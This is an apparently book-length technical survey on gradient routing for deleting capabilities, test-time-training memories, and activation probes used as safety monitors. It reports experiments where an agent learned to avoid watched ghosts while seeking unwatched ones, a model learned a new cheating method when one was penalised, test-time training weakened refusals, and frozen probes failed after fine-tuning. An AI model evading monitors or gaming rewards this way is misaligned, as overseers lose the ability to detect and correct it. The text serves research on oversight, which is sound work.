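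The masks did not achieve this alone, because training also penalised large values in the encoding. Without the penalties, and with a separate main decoder for each group of digits, the error on digits 0 to 4 was only 0.09. The second half had never learned from those digits, but what it had learned from the others was enough to draw them. A mask controls which data a region learns from, but it doesn't prevent what the region learns from being useful for other data.

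In the second experiment, Cloud and colleagues removed a region from a small language model trained on children's stories. A fifth of the stories mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers and used masks to direct learning from words typical of those stories into the new neurons. After training, they deleted these neurons and repaired the damage with a few steps of training on 64 other stories. The same deletion had almost no effect on a control model trained without routing.

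They compared this with data filtering, which means training a new model without the tree stories. When every tree story was labeled, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on tree stories. When some labels were missing, the routed model lost more of its ability on tree stories than the filtered model did, and the difference remained after retraining on 64 of them. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of data routed.

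In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, gradient routing separated virology from other text only roughly. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology papers (by 1.69). Virology showed the greater damage only after 32 steps of repair on web text and a short retraining on two virology examples. The loss was then still 0.18 above its original level on virology, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

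The third experiment used reinforcement learning with incomplete labels. An agent on a five-by-five grid earned a reward for reaching either a diamond or a ghost. The experimenters wanted it to go only to diamonds, but they could label which one it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they were watching. Its network had two subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When a label was available, a mask limited learning to the matching expert, and the experimenters trained the gate to select that expert. After training, they set the gate to use only the diamond expert.

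When each square had a 5 per cent chance of being watched, the routed agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. Another agent, which lost reward whenever the experimenters saw it reach a ghost, learned to avoid watched ghosts and seek nearby unwatched ones. The routed agent would still walk into a ghost that lay on the shortest path to a diamond.

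### Absorption

Routing's advantage over filtering when labels are missing depends on an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They claim that once a network has learned a capability in the assigned region from labelled examples, what it learns from unlabelled examples of the same capability mostly ends up there too.

Suppose a network's answer is r + c, where r is a weight inside the region and c is a weight outside it. Both start at 0, and the right answer is 1. A labelled example moves only r, while an unlabelled one moves both equally. If half the examples have labels, r moves twice as fast as c on average, and learning stops when r is 2/3 and c is 1/3. Deleting r then leaves a third of the ability. If the engineer had instead filtered out the labelled examples and trained a model with c alone, c would have reached 1 from the unlabelled half.

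Real networks may absorb more than this, because further learning about a subject may concentrate in features that already help with it. But the region can absorb learning from unlabelled examples only if it helps process them. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, a design that gives each subject its own expert and runs only one expert at a time. Deleting its tree expert made the model worse at tree stories only when every tree story had been labelled.

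Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one position in a language model's activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much of a capability ends up outside its chosen region. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, routed the Spanish to a small region, and left a fifth of it unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens (words or parts of words), although it had been trained on 144 million unlabelled ones. That is a leakage of less than 1 per cent. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these are all tiny by current standards.

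Shilov and colleagues examined the gradients in a trained model with every mask switched off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the Spanish region than in the rest of the network, as absorption predicts. However, both languages produced updates of similar size outside the region. They suggest that the direction of these updates also matters, but they did not measure direction. The evidence for low leakage is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it occurs.

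### Removing knowledge from language models

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found two problems with strict routing, in which repeated stories update only some neurons and all other text updates only the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one because the general neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Deleting the neurons assigned to those stories also did more damage the longer training had gone on, since the rest of the network had adapted to their presence. In their alternative, shared neurons learn from everything, and each repeated text also has extra neurons that are active only for that text. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the extra neurons removed over half of the model's advantage on memorised texts without making it worse at new ones.

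Shilov and colleagues dealt with the dependence differently. They switched the assigned region off while training on a share of the ordinary text, so the rest of the network had to learn to work without it. They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The region contained one of the 32 attention heads (components that combine information from different positions in the text) and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer.

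The table compares the result with two kinds of filtering and with RMU, which disrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject. The cost is the share of training computation that could be taken away from an ordinary model before its performance fell to the same level. A negative cost means the model performed better than the ordinary one, which happened because the computation saved by filtering went to training on other articles. The related subjects are medicine, chemistry and earth science. The last column gives the number of training steps, each with about 260,000 tokens of biology, that it took to bring the model's performance on biology back to the ordinary model's level.

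| Method | Cost in general knowledge | Cost in related subjects | Steps to relearn biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing, then deletion | 5% | 38% | 350 |
| Filtering out biology | −10% | 7% | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | −15% | 67% | 350 |
| RMU | not given | not given | 50 |

Routing therefore made biology about as hard to relearn as if the model had never read the biology articles, and seven times as hard as RMU did. A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test against filtered models whose training was stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the routed model's. The routed model took about as long to relearn biology as the model filtered for biology alone. Its knowledge of biology recovered faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of that knowledge only superficially.

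Routing biology to the same small region limited how well the model learned it. Before deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the computation. Looser masks and a larger region raised this to 70 per cent, but deletion then removed somewhat less of the model's biology. A developer who wants to offer biology to some customers and withhold it from others has to trade better performance before deletion against more thorough removal.

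Wrong labels affect filtering and routing differently. In the Spanish experiments, Shilov and colleagues varied the share of Spanish that the classifier missed and the share of English that it wrongly flagged. Filtering removed as much Spanish as routing only when the classifier missed none of it. Routing removed more at most other settings, but it usually left the model worse at English. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) avoids hand labelling by automatically grouping the training data by meaning and assigning the groups to separate blocks of parameters.

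In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Filtering the training data would take five training runs to offer the general model alone or with any one of the four subjects, whereas routing takes one. When half the training data had no labels, a model with its modules deleted was as capable in the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for a model trained on filtered data.

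When the labels were complete, a simpler method did about as well. It trains the general model first, freezes it, and adds a small LoRA adapter for each subject. Unlike the routed modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were active. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, and the results of both methods stayed close to those of filtering as the models grew.

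They also tested relearning on a small model trained on children's stories. On the measure that gave 60 and 85 per cent above, a short retraining raised the figure for the removed topics from 77 to 86 per cent with routing, from 78 to 87 with filtering, and from 84 to 98 with a method that edits the finished model. Other edits made after training are even easier to reverse. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a secret suppressed by such an edit returned after one to three steps of training on it, compared with two steps for the unedited model.

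Finding the right weights for such edits can be difficult. To help test whether an unlearning method does this, *LACUNA* (2026) uses masks to write invented or collected personal profiles into known weights, then checks whether the method changes those weights.

### When ordinary learning continues

The mask restricts updates only while the trainer applies it. A later update without the mask can train weights outside the region on the same subject.

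In the example with r and c, training left r at 2/3 and c at 1/3. Suppose the subject grows, so that the right answer becomes 2, and the developer trains without a mask. Both weights rise by 1/2, so half of the new learning is in c, outside the region, and deleting r now leaves 5/6 instead of 1/3. If the developer had already deleted r, training on further examples would raise c until it gave the full answer alone.

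Absorption may slow this leak in a real network. Shilov and colleagues' gradient measurements, made without masks, suggest that a well-trained region would keep absorbing new learning about its subject. But they measured how individual examples would change a finished model, and did not follow the model through a long period of ordinary training. A separate problem, suggested by Ghosal and colleagues' results, is that the rest of the network may come to depend on the region, so that deleting it later does more harm.

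In the grid experiment, Cloud and colleagues replaced the gate with an equal mixture of the two experts. The masks made the experts specialise early in training, but on average the specialisation faded, even though the masks still applied to every labelled episode.

If the developer has already deleted the region, the outcome depends on what the model learns next. The relearning tests show that training on the removed subject eventually restores it, even after filtering. Unrelated training may be safer. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3 per cent after 50 steps of training that did not involve it, though that model had been edited rather than routed. Cloud and colleagues also distinguish a capability from a disposition, the tendency to use it. If the deleted region held only the disposition, the capability remains, and further training could make the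 model inclined to use it again.

A developer can instead apply masks during later updates. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained it on an arithmetic task that it could also pass by cheating, and their monitor detected only one kind of cheating. When they penalised the attempts it flagged, the model learned to cheat in another way about 26 per cent of the time. When they let flagged attempts update only a set of added neurons, then deleted those neurons, almost all the cheating disappeared. Deleting the neurons without first routing anything to them left the cheating rate at about 22 per cent.

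Gradient routing protects one round of training, so the developer would have to repeat it in every later round that could teach the behaviour again. For a product like Composer, that would mean labelling live data every few hours. Anyone else who can train the model can leave out the masks.

Roland and colleagues do not know whether their modules would be strengthened or weakened by the training that usually follows the first stage, which teaches a model to follow instructions and act on human preferences. Because the region's location is known, a developer who keeps it can easily check after each update by switching the region off in a copy of the model and testing the copy on the subject. If the copy does better than one made the same way before the update, some of the capability now lies outside the region.

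## Models whose memory is rewritten as they read

In gradient routing, a mask determines which weights an example can change during training. Some language models divide their weights similarly during use. Most of the weights stay fixed, but one part trains on each text as the model reads it. Researchers call this test-time training, and they call the changing part a neural memory or fast weights.

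Models that rewrite their memory as they read are designed mainly to save computation. An ordinary transformer reads with attention, which stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token read so far. At each new token, the model compares a third list, the query, with all the stored keys and mixes the values whose keys match it best. This keeps the text almost intact, but the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A memory of fixed size keeps the computation per token constant, but it has to compress what the model reads.

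### The basic rule

The simplest memory is a matrix M that should return the value v when it multiplies the key k. Its error on one pair is

½|Mk − v|²

and one step of gradient descent replaces M with

M − η(Mk − v)kᵀ

where η is the step size. Suppose M starts at zero, k = (1, 0), v = (1, 2) and η = 0.5. M returns (0, 0), so Mk − v is (−1, −2). The step fills the first column of M with 0.5 and 1 and leaves the second column at zero. The memory now returns (0.5, 1) for k, which is halfway to v. If the same pair comes again, it returns (0.75, 1.5).

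This is the delta rule, which *Muir* (2026) traces to Widrow and Hoff in 1960. Plain linear attention, a simpler design, adds vkᵀ to the matrix without first subtracting what the matrix already returns. If the same pair appears twice at full strength, plain addition returns (2, 4) for k, while the delta rule still returns the correct answer.

Storing a new pair can change what the memory returns for an old key. Suppose the next key is (0.6, 0.8) and its value is (1, 0). After one more step of the same size, the memory returns (0.71, 0.82) for the first key instead of (0.5, 1), although the first pair did not appear again. This disturbance is proportional to the overlap between the two keys, so a key of (0, 1), which doesn't overlap with the first, would have caused none. But only two keys can be at right angles in two dimensions, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. The matrix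 is like the parameter s in the toy system, because every pair the model stores shares it.

The step size η also matters because each step multiplies the error on its own pair by 1 − η|k|², as in the F-15 controller example with c = η|k|². The error shrinks only if η|k|² is between 0 and 2, so designers usually scale the keys to length 1 and limit η.

### Where designers put the line

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built layers whose memory is a small model, either a single matrix or a two-layer network. Training happens in two loops. The outer loop is the developer's ordinary training, which sets most of the network, including the matrices that turn each token into a key, a value and a query. The inner loop runs whenever the model reads, and changes only the memory. The developer therefore fixes which features of a token the memory can store, while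 the text determines what the memory contains. The memory starts with the same weights for every text, then goes through a different sequence of weights for each one.

Sun and colleagues tested models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Like an ordinary transformer, both versions kept getting better at predicting the next token as the text grew to 32,000 tokens. Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000.

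*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) lets part of the main network change instead of adding a memory. A transformer consists of repeated blocks, each with an attention layer and a small feedforward network. In each block in the last quarter of the network, one feedforward network trains on the text about once every 1,000 tokens, using the same next-token task as the original training. Everything else is frozen, including the attention layers, which had made training unstable when they were updated. Each changing block also has a second, fixed feedforward network, which Tandon and colleagues describe as "safe" storage for earlier knowledge.

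In the version with 760 million parameters, 88 million numbers can change during reading, compared with 23 in the F-15's network. The model also trains on its own writing, because it takes another training step whenever its answer fills a batch.

These designs need training from the start. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, adapted existing models instead. They chose the last matrix of the feedforward network as the changing part and froze the two before it. The model reads a chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens with the current matrix, then adds

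η·VᵀZ

to it, where Z holds the network's internal activations for the chunk and V holds targets computed from nearby tokens, including later ones in the same chunk. At the end of each document, the matrix returns to its original values.

Feng and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the same further training on about 35 billion tokens, one with the changing matrix and one without. On RULER, which tests how well models find and track information in long texts, the changing matrix raised accuracy from 74.3 to 78.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8 to 77.0 per cent at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens it lowered accuracy slightly, from 96.6 to 96.1 per cent.

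Old and new information are less cleanly divided here than in Tandon and colleagues' design, because the matrix that changes already holds some of the model's general knowledge and the same numbers store both. A developer can still separate them by subtracting the original matrix, but the model processes the next token using only the sum of the original matrix and the changes. *Select-TTT* (2026) keeps the same division and makes the updates selective.

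### Surprise, momentum and forgetting in Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model with three parts that have separate roles. Attention covers a limited stretch of recent text. The long-term memory is a small network that trains as the model reads. The "persistent memory" is a set of learned vectors that store knowledge about the task. These vectors and the attention weights stay fixed while the model is in use.

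The long-term memory follows two rules:

S_t = η_t·S_{t−1} − θ_t·∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t)·M_{t−1} + S_t

Here ℓ is the squared error |M(k) − v|² on the current token x_t, and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the memory's weights. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient the surprise, because it is large when the token differs from what the memory has stored. θ sets how much the current surprise counts. S is the momentum, which carries earlier surprise forward, and η (no longer the step size) sets how fast that surprise fades. α sets how much the memory forgets. The network computes new values of θ, η and α from each token.

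A memory with one number shows how they interact. Suppose M and S start at 0, the first token pairs a key of 1 with a value of 1, and θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and α = 0. The gradient is −2, so S and M both become 0.5. If the following tokens produce no gradient, S falls to 0.25, then 0.125, while M rises to 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. Half of the change caused by the first token happens after that token has been read. If α were 0.1 at the second token, M would be 0.7 instead of 0.75.

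Behrouz and colleagues wanted this delay because the tokens that follow a surprising one may matter even if they aren't surprising themselves. But the delay also prevents anyone reading a log of the memory's changes from seeing directly which token caused each change.

Three designs connect the memory to the rest of the model. In the first, the model queries the memory and puts the results beside the current text, where attention can use or ignore them. In the second, the memory and attention run side by side and a gate combines their outputs. In the third, the text passes through the memory before it reaches attention. The first design seems to offer the clearest boundary, because a monitor could inspect the retrieved vectors before attention uses them. However, that design also multiplies attention's output by a second reading from the memory, so a monitor that inspected only the first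 reading would miss some of the memory's influence.

The models had up to 760 million parameters. In tests that hide one item in 16,000 tokens of distracting text, the first variant found it 95 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of item. Sun and colleagues' layers found the easiest kind 88 per cent of the time and the other two 4 per cent of the time or less. When Behrouz and colleagues tested the memory without attention, removing the forgetting rule lowered accuracy on long texts from 92.7 to 85.6 per cent, and removing momentum lowered it to 87.1 per cent. Removing the fixed persistent memory made almost no difference.

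These results need some caution. *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that they were hard to reproduce because Behrouz and colleagues released no code with the paper and left several design choices unclear. Tandon and colleagues also found much weaker recall in related designs, though they did not test Titans. At 16,000 tokens, their model found the hidden item 43 to 46 per cent of the time. A model with the same 8,000-token attention window but no trained memory did about as well, at 41 to 50 per cent, presumably because the item often lay inside the window. At 128,000 tokens, their model found the item at most 6 per cent of the time, compared with 64 to 99 per cent for full attention.

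Yet the same kind of model predicted ordinary text slightly better than full attention did at 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times as fast. Its memory seems to hold the subject and style of a text, but few exact details, so an engineer could not count on using the memory to recover what the model had read.

### Components that change at different rates

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) places all these designs on one scale, according to how often their components update. The paper assigns attention in an ordinary transformer an infinite rate because it responds to every token, and the feedforward weights a rate of zero because they never change after training. It proposes filling the range between these extremes with a chain of feedforward networks that update at different intervals. The faster networks adapt quickly but soon forget, and some of what they lose can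 be recovered from the slower ones, which keep information longer.

Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new long-term memories. Drexler's forgetful expert had much the same limitation, but Behrouz and colleagues consider it a defect and argue for models that do not rely on separate training and testing phases. This would remove the separation that kept Drexler's test results valid over time.

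Updating components at different rates offers a kind of modularity in time rather than space. If one component updates every 1,000 tokens and another every million, a supervisor could retest the second far less often. Over a text of 100,000 tokens, the first would update 100 times while the second stayed the same. But the slow component's effect on the output still depends on the fast ones, so testing it alone would not cover the whole model.

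Hope, the model they built on these ideas, combines the chain with a version of Titans that changes its own learning rule. According to *VisionHOPE* (2026), five linked memories hold the stored content, produce the keys and values, and set the learning rate and the rate of forgetting. All five can change as the model reads, so the same token can produce a different key later on, and the memory may store it more or less strongly. In Sun and colleagues' layers, the matrices that produce keys and values are fixed, so a key means the same thing throughout a text.

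This also makes stability harder to ensure. In the basic rule, an engineer can keep η|k|² between 0 and 2 by fixing limits in advance. When a changing memory produces both the key and the step size, the engineer has to enforce those limits separately. *VisionHOPE* reports that the unrestricted rule hindered stability in image models, and adds a scheme to control the step size.

Behrouz and colleagues report promising results for Hope on learning new languages, answering questions about new documents and reasoning over long texts. Hope rewrites part of its own learning rule, but its developers set the procedure for doing so. Unlike some current agents, it does not choose when to train or what to train on.

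### Memories in deployed models

The delta rule is already in commercial use. Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model available as an online service, has about three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full attention layer, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*. Qwen3.6 has the same design, according to Hugging Face's documentation. Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with a forgetting gate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes its memory as a 128 by 128 matrix whose size doesn't change with the length of the text. The layer scales its keys to length 1 and keeps the step size between 0 and 1, which satisfies the stability condition above. The full attention layers can still look up exact details.

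*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes similar mixtures in other frontier models, some with full attention and some with a sliding window.

Developers do not usually say that these models train while they run, and whether the models do depends partly on whether the matrix counts as weights or activations. It changes by gradient descent, as weights do, but exists only while the model handles one input, as activations do. A company could truthfully promise that Qwen3.5's released weights never change, because the matrix is not among them. The same promise would be false for Feng and colleagues' method while the model was working with a document, because the method alters a matrix that the developer released.

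For memory that lasts between sessions, however, written files have strong support. In 凤凰网科技's June 2026 interview *对话Gemini负责人*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, preferred a personal store of files to training separate weights for each user. Files would also be easier to supervise.

### What the memory's error measures

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that a trained memory's error is a poor guide to whether the memory is working. The error measures how far the memory is from returning the right values for its keys, so it is an obvious thing to monitor.

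Researchers first gave a finished model more gradient steps on each piece of text. This reduced the memory's error but made the model worse at its task. Then they trained new models whose memories moved up the gradient instead of down, so every step increased the error. A language model trained this way had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the normal version. Replacing the queries with the keys, which would badly damage ordinary attention, also made no real difference.

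In the language model that Liu, Elflein and colleagues tested, the memory's objective was to make Mk point in the same direction as v. A step down the gradient adds a multiple of vkᵀ to the memory, while the reversed version steps up the gradient and subtracts it. If the rest of the network trains alongside the reversed memory, it can flip the sign of v, which gives the same result. They prove that a broad class of these memories, including some with several layers, can be rewritten as a form of linear attention. They conclude that the memories mix information from earlier tokens rather than storing and retrieving it in the usual sense.

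That conclusion is too strong if it means that nothing from the earlier text remains, because linear attention also carries information forward in a matrix. The experiments do show that the error can rise while the model works normally and fall while it works badly, so an engineer who used it as a health signal could get false alarms and miss real problems. The study did not cover models like Tandon and colleagues', in which the memory trains on next-token prediction. In those models the error measures how well the model predicts the text, though a model that predicts well may still behave unsafely.

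### Fixed weights and a changing function

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model with no trained memory only partly avoids these difficulties. Its weights stay the same, but the function it computes can still vary.

They consider one transformer block, in which attention passes a vector to a feedforward network whose first matrix is W. Let a be the vector attention produces for a token by itself, and a′ the vector it produces when there is earlier text, or context. The block with context gives exactly the same output as the block without context would give if W changed by

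ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

This matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column multiplied by a row. It is the smallest change that matches the feedforward network's input in this way.

For example, the matrix W = diag(1, 2) keeps the first number in a vector and doubles the second. If context changes the vector from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the difference is (0, 1), which W turns into (0, 2). Multiplying (0, 2), written as a column, by the row (1, 0) gives a ΔW with a 2 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. W + ΔW turns the old vector (1, 0) into (1, 2), which is what the original W does to (1, 1).

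Dherin and colleagues checked a version of this result for complete blocks on a ten-layer transformer, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more general transformer blocks and other token positions.

The identity does not prove that the model is learning. If a shop till multiplies a quantity by a price of 2, raising the quantity from 1 to 3 gives the same total as keeping the quantity at 1 and raising the price to 6, but the till has not learned a new price. Any change in the input to a matrix can likewise be described as a change in the matrix, provided the original input is not zero. The formula therefore holds even for a network with random weights reading nonsense. Dherin and colleagues say this, and stress that the hardware never computes ΔW. They also show that the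 successive changes can be written as steps of gradient descent, but note that this is true of any sequence of additions, because one can always choose an error whose gradient is the next addition.

ΔW also depends on the token. Suppose the same context moves another token's vector from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The correct output is still (1, 2), but the ΔW from the first token gives (0, 2). A trained memory, by contrast, applies the same matrix to every query until the next update. When Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed change to many queries, it also worked fairly well on new queries, but only in a one-layer model of a simple mathematical task.

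Better evidence of learning comes from a comparison with real training. A transformer received examples of a linear relationship, either as context or as fine-tuning data. Both reduced the error on new cases in similar ways, and the implied changes to the weights pointed in similar directions. This suggests that context can substitute for training on such tasks, but it doesn't show that a large language model learns from every conversation.

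A fixed model computes the same function of its entire input, apart from any deliberate randomness. But its answer to the latest question also depends on the earlier context, so each context defines its own function from question to answer. This helps explain how behaviour can shift over a long conversation without any update to the model. A supervisor who tests the model only with short prompts examines only a few of these functions.

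The same reasoning applies to a trained memory that starts in the same state for every text. Its state depends only on the fixed weights and the text so far, so the whole system is also a fixed function of its entire input. This is no longer true when the memory carries over from one session to the next.

### What a monitor can read

The table shows which parts of each design change during reading and what an engineer could record.

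| Design | Changes during reading | Stays fixed | Useful record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | Stored keys and values | All weights | The text |
| Sun and colleagues' layers | A small model in each layer | The rest of the network | The text and copies of the small models |
| Titans | Long-term memory and its momentum | Attention weights and persistent memory | Gates, gradients, and copies of memory and momentum |
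| Tandon and colleagues' model | One feedforward network in each of the last quarter of blocks | Everything else | Inputs, outputs and the change after each batch |
| Feng and colleagues' method | Last matrix of chosen feedforward networks | Everything else | The matrix added after each chunk |
| Hope | Stored content and parts of the learning rule | The schedule of updates | Copies of all the memories, with the time of each update |

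Gates are the easiest to log, because each is a small set of numbers with a known role. *Decision Titan* (2026) puts a Titans-style memory in an agent that has to remember instructions in a maze, and plots the forgetting gate, write strength, momentum and error at every step. A log like this can show that a passage caused an unusually large write, or that the memory was suddenly cleared, but not what the memory stored.

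An engineer can find out which text influenced an answer by tracing the answer backwards. *DeltaTrace* (2026) does this for Gated DeltaNet by following each output's dependence back through the successive states of the memory and giving every earlier token a score. This is more informative than a gate log, but it can only explain an answer after the model has produced one.

An engineer can also save a snapshot of the memory and test it later. In the first example, multiplying the saved matrix by (1, 0) returns (0.5, 1). In a real model the keys are internal vectors with no obvious meaning, so the engineer has to know which ones to try. Liu, Elflein and colleagues found that in one trained model the queries looked quite different from the keys, so testing a memory with its own keys may not show what the model retrieves from it in use. A safer test is to load the snapshot into a copy of the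 whole model and ask ordinary questions.

Snapshots also let engineers undo an update. If a model has read a malicious document, an engineer can restore the memory from before it and lose only what the model has read since that snapshot. This is much less disruptive than going back to an earlier release. But the snapshot has to include everything that carries information forward. Suppose that in the one-number example the engineer resets M to 0 just after the first token but leaves S at 0.5. The next tokens add 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, so M approaches 0.5 and half of the unwanted change comes back.

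Feng and colleagues' method seems to allow more precise removal, because each chunk adds a separate matrix that the engineer could subtract later. Subtracting it removes the chunk's direct contribution but not its indirect one, since the chunk also changed the activations from which later layers computed their updates. Removing both requires resetting the memory and having the model read the text again without that chunk.

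A full reset is the strongest control in these designs, and it resembles disengaging the F-15's network. It is safer here because the model returns to a state its developers have tested and doesn't have to fly a damaged aircraft. But a reset limits only how long a bad change lasts. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that test-time training can weaken a model's trained refusals even without harmful data, although the larger models they tested were barely affected in that case. In their tests the weights returned to normal after each answer, but by then the user had already received it. To prevent this, a supervisor has to check the changed model before it replies or limit in advance what an update can do.

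## Monitors built for one version of a model and used on the next

A supervisor checking a changed model usually has a monitor built for the old one. This matters little if the monitor reads the model's answers, which are still the same kind of text, but much more if it is a probe, because an update can change the meaning of the activations a probe reads. Probes take little compute to run and are already in commercial use. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites Kramár and colleagues, who say their research informed the probes that guard public versions of Google's Gemini against misuse.

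### How a probe can rank well and still fail

A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold. The score is

s = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, activations of (1.5, 1) score 2. If an update adds (0.5, −0.5) to the activations on every input, it adds 1.5 to every score, whatever the input is about.

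Such a shift affects two common measures of a probe differently. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that raise an alarm. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose a probe scores two benign inputs at −2 and −1 and two harmful ones at 1 and 2, and raises an alarm above a threshold of 0. The AUC is 1 and the false-positive rate is zero. If a model update raises every score by 1.5, the benign inputs score −0.5 and 0.5 and the harmful ones 2.5 and 3.5. The AUC is still 1 because every harmful input still outranks every benign one, but half the benign inputs now raise an alarm. An update that lowered every score by 1.5 would also leave the AUC at 1, but the probe would miss half the harmful inputs. An AUC of 1 means that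 some threshold would separate the two groups, but the one in use may not. A probe's threshold has no fixed physical meaning, unlike the command limits on NASA's F-15.

### Probes left unchanged through twelve kinds of update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026), Duan trained probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then updated the models without changing the probes. The four monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them. Duan trained each monitor at six layers, five times per layer on different samples of the data.

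The twelve updates included five kinds of compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs fewer resources to run. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, one each for following instructions, safety, and removing personal information from text. For the other four, Duan merged each of these fine-tunes into the model's main weights and fine-tuned a compressed model for safety. Some compressed versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations. In all of them, the probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan called a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more a big drop, and treated a probe as unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

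| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Big drop | Unusable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compression (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Compression (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Compression (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a compressed model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

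Engineers design compression to keep a model's outputs the same, and in these models it also left the activations that probes read nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, and nothing in the training keeps the internal coordinates fixed. Merging the LoRA weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in weights rather than from how the model was run. The updated activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. When Duan retrained probes on them in 42 cases, the probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC.

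Duan concludes that fine-tuning a compressed model is especially damaging. The table is weak evidence for this because its last row covers only the safety fine-tune, while the two rows above it average over three different fine-tunes.

The personal-information monitor failed most often, with a big drop in 57 per cent of combinations, compared with 36 per cent for harmful requests, 21 per cent for high-stakes situations and 8 per cent for unsafe prompts among similar safe ones. Duan suggests that personal information may occupy minor directions in the activations, which training displaces easily. Some of the fine-tunes also retrained the models to handle such text differently. This monitor also started with the lowest AUC, a median of 0.85, so a smaller drop would make it unusable. But retraining a behaviour does not always break its monitor. The monitor for unsafe prompts was the most stable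 of the four, even though the safety fine-tunes changed how the models handled unsafe requests.

A small drop in AUC can accompany a much larger drop in detection at the false-positive rate a monitor is set to. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent fell by 10 percentage points. In a smaller test of 12 combinations, monitors that read the model's responses lost more AUC (0.082) than those that read only the prompt (0.030).

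Duan also tried to predict the damage from information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, and how far apart the probe's two classes lie. The predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the actual changes in AUC, compared with about 0.6 for the average of similar cases. A developer who could recheck only 30 per cent of the monitors would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops by using the predictions than by using simpler methods. But a developer with a new model would have to make predictions for a model missing from the training data, and in that case the predictions were hardly better than the averages (0.67 against 0.64).

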